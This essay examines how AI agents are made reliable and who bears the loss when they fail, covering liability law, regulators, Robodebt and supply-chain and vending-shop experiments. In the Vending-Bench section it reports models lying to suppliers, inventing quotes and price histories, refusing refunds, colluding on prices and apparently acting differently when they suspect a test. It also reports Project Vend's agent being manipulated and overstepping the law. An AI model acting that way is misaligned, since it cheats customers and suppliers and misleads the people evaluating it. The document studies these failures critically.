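Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model simply makes them explicit. This is only partly convincing. A trial in a real hospital includes the nurses who don't scan the saline, even if nobody anticipated them, while a proof leaves them out unless somebody put them in the model. They also argue that if AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, somebody should be able to build an accurate world model. Even if that is true of such systems, it gives little reassurance about Knight Capital's software, which caused huge losses without doing any planning.

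They are more persuasive about partial proofs. They write that even if the ambitious versions fail, it would still be useful to prove narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials or that a remote off switch always works. The hospital could similarly prove that its payment software never sends money to an account outside the approved list. The proof would not depend on what the model produces, so it would still hold after a model update or a hostile message, the two cases where counting clean tests works worst. The hospital would also have to do the proof only once, whereas it has to repeat tests for each new model.

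Such proofs cover only what has been specified. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects excludes badly configured systems, attacks on suppliers and deception of staff, and recommends other defences against them. A fraudster could still get the hospital to pay him by persuading a clerk to add his account to the approved list. Similarly, a council could prove that its software sends no refusal without an official's signature, but it would need other evidence that the official had read the tenant's letter.

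## The view that someone must answer for the harm

If a fraudster gets past the hospital's verified payment software, somebody has to bear the loss. No test, cap or proof will cover everything that can go wrong, so some lawyers and legislators focus on who should bear such losses. They want the party that could have prevented a harm to pay for it, and the people harmed to have a practical way to get a remedy.

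A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them, and it usually knows its own product better than an inspector does, so this approach doesn't depend on a regulator foreseeing the failure.

### Why the usual ways of managing an agent fail

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on economics and the common law about people who act for others. Economists call the person who hands over a task the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*, and study the costs that arise because the two have different information and aims. The common law of agency sets out the duties they owe each other. Kolt uses this law as an analogy, since American law currently treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent.

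An employer can't be sure that a job candidate is competent, and may not be able to tell later whether she did the job well. A business that gives a general-purpose AI agent a specialised task has the same problems. The law requires a human agent to tell her principal any important facts she knows, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows".

Agents must use discretion because their instructions are incomplete. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't specified which goods the agent may sell, how it may advertise them or when it should ask permission. Longer instructions would help, but writing them takes time that delegation was supposed to save.

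The law also requires agents to be loyal. A human agent may not secretly profit from her client's business or use the client's confidential information for herself. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them have their own interests, and an agent might pass a customer's data to its developer for marketing or training new models.

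Employers manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, all of which work worse on software. A bonus is useless because "robots don't necessarily care about money," as the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it in a line Kolt quotes. Designing an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Agents also often fail because they can't do the task, and a bonus wouldn't fix that.

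Monitoring is expensive when an agent acts faster than people can follow, and a second AI system that monitors the first may share its weaknesses. To enforce rules, an employer can dismiss a worker, and a court can fine or imprison her. The owner of an AI agent can switch it off, unless the business has come to depend on it, but the threat of a fine won't deter the software.

Kolt would therefore divide liability among the people and companies behind the agent, according to their ability to prevent the harm and their resources to repair it. He warns against simply copying agency law, under which a principal's liability depends partly on how much control she has over her agent. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

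The two criteria can conflict. A start-up with three employees might be best placed to fix its trading agent, while the company whose model it uses has far more money. Making the larger company pay would compensate the customer, but the start-up would have little reason to fix the agent unless the larger company could recover the money from it. Kolt doesn't rank the criteria, so a court would still have to choose between them.

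### One wrong trade and four possible defendants

According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, an OpenAI employee built a bot called Lobstar Wilde and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February 2026, after running for less than three days, it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 by the bot's own account.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Suppose an investor connects a start-up's agent, which runs on a large developer's model, to her brokerage account. She tells it to buy $500 of Ford shares and it buys $5,000. The price falls 20% before she notices, so she loses $1,000, which is $900 more than she would have lost on the order she gave.

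| Possible defendant | What it could have done | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set a $500 limit or approved each order | She gave a clear instruction |
| Broker | Held an order ten times the usual size | She chose the agent and accepted the terms |
| Agent provider | Compared the order with her instruction | Its terms exclude trading losses |
| Model developer | Trained the model to make fewer such errors | It never saw the account or the order |

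At present the customer would probably bear the loss. Finder compared the published terms for AI trading products at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's support staff can compare her instruction with what the agent did, which would give her evidence but not a refund. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects customers when a brokerage fails, but doesn't cover a mistaken trade at a solvent one.

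These terms don't settle the matter, because American securities law doesn't let customers waive a broker's legal duties. But those duties may not cover this case. A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, and here it recommended nothing. The market access rule requires brokers to block orders that look mistaken, but a $5,000 order is too ordinary to look mistaken.

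If she sued the start-up, it would rely on its terms of service in its defense. A negligence claim would also be difficult, since many American courts don't allow one for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. The model developer is even further removed from her. However, if its model misread amounts in hundreds of different trading apps, the developer could fix the problem in all of them at once.

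Who pays for mistakes affects what gets fixed. Suppose the start-up's customers place 2 million orders a year, and one in 10,000 contains a $900 mistake, so customers lose $180,000 a year. A check that compares each order with the instruction would cost $50,000 a year and catch 80% of these mistakes, saving $144,000. If customers bear the losses, the start-up has little reason to buy the check unless it fears losing business. If the start-up bears them, the check saves it a net $94,000 a year.

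But few people will hire a lawyer over $900. If only one customer in ten claims, the start-up expects to pay $18,000 a year, and the check would save it just $14,400, so leaving the mistakes in would be cheaper than paying for the check. A rule requiring automatic refunds would restore the incentive, if logs and identifiers showed which agent placed the order and on what instruction.

If an agent manipulates a price, an investor on the other side of the trade may have to show that somebody intended the manipulation. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, points out that securities laws often assume an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. There may be no such person if the agent found the strategy by itself.

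### The House letter and the SEC's response

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to clarify who is responsible when AI agents trade for retail investors. Their letter contains 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The members ask what liability AI developers bear for this trading, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties. They also ask when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether it must act in the user's best interest. Finally, they ask whether the SEC has required or recommended order limits, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes.

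The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July. There appears to have been no public reply, and the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported finding none by 13 August in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* The silence is weak evidence of what the SEC thinks, since agencies often answer such letters late or privately, and members of the minority party can't compel an answer.

Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, according to elmerdata.ai. This makes it clear who is responsible when a broker builds its own agent. Responsibility is much less clear when the broker supplies the account, a start-up supplies the agent and the customer connects them, because each can say that another party deployed the agent. Atkins (2026) acknowledged a similar difficulty when discussing blockchain-based markets in *Remarks by Chairman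 Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. The law has separate categories for brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies, but one piece of software can now do the work of several.

American officials discussed the subject again in October but did not resolve it. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes Steve Randich, an executive at FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, as saying that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI". Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reports that the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". On 23 October the SEC announced that its examiners would assess whether firms' use of AI meets their existing duties and matches what they tell investors, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027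 Examination Priorities*. All three statements are mainly about AI that firms use themselves.

*FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, published by The Paypers, reports that under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, firms and their senior managers keep their existing duties when another company supplies the AI, and that calling a business a "technology provider" doesn't exempt it from authorisation. When customers bring their own agents, the regulator asks firms to work out what the agent is allowed to do and to consider what liabilities they would take on by accepting its payment instructions, but it doesn't say who pays for a mistake.

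### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

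The directive also eases some of the difficulties of suing over software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If a faulty component made the whole product defective, the makers of both can be liable for the full damage, so an injured person wouldn't have to divide the blame between an agent's provider and the model's developer.

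However, the directive covers only harm to individuals in the form of death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data files. A worker injured by a forklift under a warehouse agent's control could claim. The investor who lost $900 could not, because her loss is purely financial, and neither could a wholesaler whose agent ordered too much fish. A tenant who lost housing support would have no claim for the money itself. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI where someone was at fault, so national law still governs those claims.

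### Audits and insurance

A person who sues a company for carelessness needs evidence of what it did, and the company holds most of that evidence. Independent audits could provide some of it before anybody is hurt. Legislators in Illinois and California have taken up the idea in SB 315 and AB 1405.

Illinois's SB 315 covers audits of large AI developers. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would let the public report misconduct. These rules matter because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. But an auditor who examines a developer's safety procedures will learn little about how a particular council uses the model. The council would need its own audit, including a sample of the letters its agent had read and the decisions that followed.

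Audits also help insurers, who need to know how risky a company is. An insurer that expects to pay $180,000 a year in claims for the trading start-up could offer it a much lower premium if it installs the $50,000 check. The insurer would then enforce a safety standard without a regulator having to write one. This assumes that the start-up is liable, because it has little to insure if its terms of service leave customers with the losses.

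Insurance for AI agents exists but is new. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses when an AI system performs much worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. Other insurers are withdrawing from this risk. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, so a business's ordinary policy may not cover its ordering agent.

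Insurers normally set premiums from years of claims, and nobody has that record for language model agents. An insurer can guess at the risk and charge extra for the uncertainty, or refuse to offer cover, and either reaction is understandable.

### Appeals against public bodies

A tenant who loses her housing support needs the decision reversed more than she needs damages two years later. European, British and American rules already give people some rights to human review of automated decisions. These rights help a tenant to an extent that depends largely on what happens to her while she waits for the review.

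In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, since a person with no income may be unable to pursue an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The difference affects how much a mistake costs the agency. An agency that has to keep paying during an appeal has a reason to decide quickly, but if payments stop first, the claimant goes without the money until the appeal is decided.

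Some harm occurs without a decision that the affected person can appeal. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) gives the example of a system that wrongly marks a benefits application as suspicious, which delays help while officials look into it. The applicant hasn't been refused, so she may have no decision to challenge. It would help to set a deadline after which the agency must either pay provisionally or give a defensible reason for not paying.

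An appeal also corrects only one case unless the agency applies the result to others. Two older automated systems show how much this matters. Neither used a language model, so they are no guide to how often such models make mistakes, but they are good evidence of how governments respond when a computer system harms people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

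Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The averaging would make it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$13,000 of income over the 13 fortnights without work, and calculate a debt. She would then have to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

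The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the method was inconsistent with social security law.

People who appealed could win. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, but the government didn't challenge the ruling in a higher court and continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

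Refunds followed in 2020, about five years after the first debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million, or less than A$300 on average for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

The lawsuits got people's money back, which supports the case for strong remedies, but liability failed as a deterrent. The government had expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, and the compensation came from taxpayers, not from the ministers and officials who had kept it going. The public service commissioner later found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but could not penalise those who had already left.

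A similar failure with a language model might be harder to put right. Robodebt used the same faulty formula on everyone, so one legal argument covered hundreds of thousands of people and officials could find them in a database. If a model mishandled some letters about seasonal work but not others, its victims' cases would differ, and they might struggle to sue together or even to find out that they had something in common.

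### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to show afterwards that they had paid their own share of the costs. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit if a parent could not account for a small part of it. A family that received €10,000 and owed €1,500 of the costs, but could prove only €1,300, might have to repay all €10,000.

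From 2013 a statistical model also scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law, not from the model.

Parents could appeal here too, but appeals seldom helped them because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

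In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for several hundred families. The government announced general compensation of at least €30,000 per affected parent only in December 2020, more than a decade after the first families ran into trouble. At the time, officials estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. They have since recognised roughly 40,000, so the minimum total is about €1.2 billion.

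The Dutch case shows the danger of relying on appeals alone. A human judge can review an automated decision carefully and still uphold it if the rule itself is unjust. Having an official examine high-scoring applications was not enough either, because a family could still lose everything.

### Harm that comes too fast or cannot be repaired

Critics object that liability takes effect after the damage is done. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and no settlement could repair that. A judgment three years later would also come too late for a wholesaler that went bankrupt because of its agent's orders.

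Supporters reply that liability works mainly because companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and knows it would have to pay, it faces an expected cost of $10 million a year before anything goes wrong. It should be willing to spend a good part of that on caps, tests and staff. Companies also fear for their reputations, which can suffer long before a court rules.

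This reply is reasonable for a large company with a foreseeable risk. It is weaker for a start-up with $5 million in assets, which can't lose more than it has. The same 1% chance costs it at most $50,000 a year on average, so it has almost no financial reason to prevent losses beyond its assets. Lemley and Casey, whom Kolt cites on this point, add that deterrence works efficiently only if people can predict the behaviour they are meant to prevent. A developer can't estimate the cost of a failure nobody has imagined, although it can pay for general precautions such as a cap.

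Compulsory insurance would make a start-up pay for more of the risk it creates. But insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, and one faulty model update could produce claims from thousands of businesses in a week. American nuclear law handles a comparable problem by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and, after a large accident, to contribute to a shared fund. Legislators could require the same of AI developers, but they would have to decide how large the fund should be with little evidence of what a large accident would cost.

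Even a generous fund would need a way to decide who had caused the harm. If 10,000 agents each sell a few shares and the price collapses, every owner can truthfully say that the price would have collapsed even without her agent's order. A court that asks whether each defendant made a difference would find nobody liable.

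## Whether good average results show reliability: supply chains and shops

Suppose a small grocer loses $100 every week to spoiled food and missed sales. If an agent did the ordering, the loss would be $60 in 98% of weeks and $1,500 in the rest. The average loss would then be 0.98 × $60 + 0.02 × $1,500 = $88.80 a week, which is less than $100. But a grocer with $1,000 in the bank could not survive a $1,500 loss, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 65%.

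A 13-week trial could easily miss the problem, because the agent has a 77% chance of having no bad weeks in that time. If it had none, the grocer would conclude that the agent was 40% cheaper and perfectly steady.

Adopters usually compare models' average results with those of the people the models would replace. In simulated supply chains, the models' averages are already very good. Fewer experiments test whether their worst results are tolerable, which a good average doesn't establish.

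### The Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next one up the chain. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in storage costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1 a week. The players try to minimize the whole chain's total cost.

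Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This small change causes a lot of trouble because beer takes two weeks to arrive after a supplier ships it. A retailer whose stock is falling might order 12 cases, eight to cover sales and four to refill the shelves. Nothing extra arrives the next week, so it orders 12 again, forgetting the beer already on its way. The retailer's orders have tripled while customers' purchases have only doubled, and the wholesaler orders even more from the distributor. Supply chain researchers call this growth in order swings along the chain the *bullwhip effect*.

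The human benchmark came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers got similar results. For the AI version, they gave each position to a separate copy of the same model and ran 30 games under identical conditions. They also tried two kinds of help, a limit on each agent's budget and a central program that told every agent what customers were buying that week.

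| Player | Average cost over 20 weeks, no help | With both kinds of help |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | not tried |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B (Alibaba) | $728 | $652 |

The best result, a cost of $652, is 80% below the students' average. It came from a very small model, which the detailed results list under another name, Qwen2.5 3B. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini ran up costs of $7,093 without help, more than twice the students' average. This fell to $2,171 when the central program also supplied five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied.

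The 80% figure depends heavily on how one averages the students' costs. The $3,207 average covers eleven teams, whose costs ranged from $696 to $8,785. The best AI set-up saved 62% compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, and only 6% compared with the best team. GPT-5 mini without help spent a third less than the human average, but seven of the eleven teams spent less than it typically did.

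Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team of students, which ran up costs of $208,920. Including it would raise the students' average cost to about $20,350. Leaving it out is defensible, since the students may have misunderstood the game or mistyped an order. But people evidently have rare, large losses too, and a company choosing between human buyers and agents would want to compare the worst results of both, which would take more than twelve teams.

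### Different results from identical games

Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Software outside the model can reject an order that breaks a stated rule, but the company still needs another way to decide what to order that week.

Models that followed the rules still had very different results from one game to the next. Long and colleagues measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the average. In 25-week games without help, this was 26% for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's games cost $3,927 on average, but its worst cost $8,644. Customers, instructions and rules were the same every time, so the differences came from the models.

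For each week, Long and colleagues also compared the orders each position placed across all 30 games. The retailer's orders hardly varied, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. Each position's orders also tended to vary more in later weeks. An odd order in week 3 changes how much stock the agent has in week 6, which changes what it orders then, and so on. The researchers call this growth in variation the *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when they held customer demand at four cases a week, so the agents were not simply overreacting to customers.

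They also explain the growth with a simplified mathematical model. Each position forecasts demand and orders enough to reach a target stock, and that target varies a little at random, with variance σ². For the *k*th position up the chain, the variance of its orders between games is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand covered by the target stock, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, then Γ is 2.6. If each agent's target has a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 cases and the factory's at least 7.5, even though the two agents are equally erratic. The formula allows negative orders and assumes that the random variations are independent, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what a real chain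 would do.

The agents became less consistent as the game went on, even though they could see the results of their earlier orders. A company that watched only the first month would probably underestimate the variation.

### Repeated sampling, training and budget limits

One remedy is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. This works if the model usually gives a sensible answer and occasionally a strange one. Long and colleagues tried it with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but orders still varied widely between games, and extreme ones still occurred.

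They conclude that the model has no stable ordering rule that voting could recover. If it tends to fail to count beer that is already on its way, most of a hundred answers will contain the same error. A shared mistake alone would make every game equally bad, so it can't fully explain why the games differed. They also attribute the differences to randomness in each order, which voting reduces but doesn't remove, and which the supply chain then amplifies.

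Training worked much better. Software ran groups of games with the same model, compared the costs, and adjusted the model towards the decisions that had cost less. The practice games used randomly generated demand, and the researchers then tested the model on the standard pattern. They also tried capping what agents could spend over the whole game at twice total customer demand, which needs no training.

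| Qwen-3 4B, 30 games of 25 weeks | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget limit improved reliability almost as much as training did, though it lowered average cost less. A company that rents its model from a supplier and can't retrain it can still use a budget limit. Using both was only slightly better than training alone. These results are the best direct support so far for the engineers who want caps outside the model.

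The results are less useful to a real company because the successful method trained one model for all four positions, using what happened at each of them. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Real retailers and factories are usually different companies that don't share their costs, so many of them could train a model only on their own.

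The budget limit has a different weakness, because whoever set it knew how much beer customers would buy. A hospital does not know next winter's demand for saline. If its limit allowed twice the usual amount and a flu wave tripled demand, the limit would cause a shortage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a limit is hard. They also found that the benefit varied by model and by length of run. Over 20 weeks, the limit cut average costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Over 25 weeks, it cut Qwen-3 4B's costs by 22%, perhaps because the model's mistakes had more time to build up.

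Small changes to the instructions also affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with minimising "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", which reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. In their results, GPT-5 mini's average cost rose by 22%, from $2,142 to $2,620, and Qwen's rose by 70%, from $728 to $1,236, although they describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible. Chance could account for some of GPT-5 mini's increase, but Qwen's is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. A manager who rewrites one sentence of an agent's instructions may therefore need to test the agent again, just as if the supplier had changed the model.

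More information didn't always help either. Telling agents what customers were buying that week reduced costs for every model. But the advanced models did worse when they also received the past demand and the analysis, which had helped GPT-4o mini so much.

Thirty games are enough to show that results vary, but not to find the rarest disasters. The grocer's one-in-fifty loss has a 55% chance of not appearing in 30 games. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 games without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 10%.

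### Project Vend

Real customers lie to agents and ask them for discounts, which nobody does in the Beer Game. Anthropic found this in early 2025, when it let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

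The shop lost money. Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and sometimes free goods. After one joked about wanting a tungsten cube and others joined in, the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

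For a time the agent also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. The agent then announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal later that day. Anthropic does not know what caused this, and a test of ordering decisions would probably not have covered it.

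The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. Anthropic would not hire it to run a shop, but thought that better tools and models would fix many of its faults.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that tested this prediction. The company moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, reminders, a better web browser and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also collect payment before it ordered. It could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

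Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes, and one of the simplest, was an instruction requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

The supervising agent was much less successful. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop at least as much per item as discounts did. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of them overall. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the supervisor. Both agents ran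 on the same model, so they had many of the same blind spots.

Several serious mistakes involved the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The two agents worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound and were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent offered him a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the supervisor and announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive, so people had to take back control.

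These agents had no extra defences against manipulation, so a company that added some might do better. The improvement between phases is also hard to explain, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months, while its employees were getting tired of demanding discounts. No second shop kept the old set-up for comparison, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

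Results also got worse with new customers. Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try the set-up in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Such losses depend on who is trying to cause them, so a shop could do well for months in a friendly office and then lose everything in a week.

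Andon Labs ran similar shops elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The company has since tried agents in larger premises, but little public information is available about them. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an unsigned summary page, reports that one agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and a loss on one event. Sales figures are hard to interpret without the costs or the number of times staff had to help.

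### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending business, where they can be compared under the same rules. Petersson (2025) reported that in the first version, *Vending-Bench*, the better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Others fell into what he calls "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

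The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over several runs.

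The best scores have risen quickly. In late September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, nearly twice the $8,018 of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been a leading model in February. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. That estimate is a calculation, and without results from people who ran the simulated machine, the test can't show whether the models are better or worse than ordinary shopkeepers.

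The score also leaves out how a model made its money. Andon Labs read the models' emails, notes and reasoning for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers an earlier examination of Opus 5.

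| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, refused refunds |

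In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money, because it saw no clear penalty. In a version of the test where models shared a location, several coordinated prices with competitors.

Models could score highly without dishonesty. Astra made the most money without lying, and GPT-5.6 Sol won a set of competitive runs in which it paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. But a buyer comparing models only by their balances would rank GPT-6 Sol just behind Astra and not learn about the unpaid goods. In a real business, a supplier could demand payment, refuse further orders or sue, but the simulation counts the money saved as profit.

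The instructions may have encouraged this, because they tell the model that only its bank balance counts. A company could give its agent different instructions. That is a reason to test an agent with the instructions it will have in use, and to count broken promises and refused refunds as well as profit.

A low score can also mislead. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November after recalling details from the paper that describes the test. It treated bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers as possible traps, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The result may reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test more than how well it can run a shop.

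Each score comes from only a few runs. If a model completes five runs without a collapse, a tester can rule out only collapse rates above about 45%. An average can also hide a collapse that does occur. Suppose a model finishes four runs with $15,000 and one with $100. Its ordinary average is about $12,000, which would have ranked it second or third in September. Andon Labs also lets visitors rank models by geometric mean, which multiplies the five results together and takes the fifth root. The same model's geometric mean is only about $5,500. A company worried about ruin would learn more from the geometric mean than from the ordinary average, and more still from the worst run.

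### Evidence from working supply chains

Independent researchers do not appear to have published a study of language model agents placing real orders across a working supply chain that reports stock shortages, waste and performance in the worst weeks. Long and colleagues write that most uses so far cover narrow tasks, such as forecasting demand or suggesting when to restock.

A retailer that has let an agent reorder stock for a year knows how often it ran out of milk, but has little reason to publish the figure. Software suppliers have an incentive to publish only their most satisfied customers' results. A useful study would need to count how often staff corrected the agent, as well as how often stock ran out. In Project Vend, staff stopped an onion contract that would otherwise have gone ahead, and the shop's accounts would not have shown that they had stepped in.

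Simulation is the only practical way for a wholesaler to check its own agent for rare losses before deploying it, because a simulation can repeat the same month thousands of times. Ruling out disasters more frequent than one in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster. At Andon Labs' reported prices, 3,000 simulated years would cost about $312,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $2.4 million with Astra. A small model in a simpler simulation would cost much less, and Qwen's results suggest that a small model may be good enough for routine ordering.

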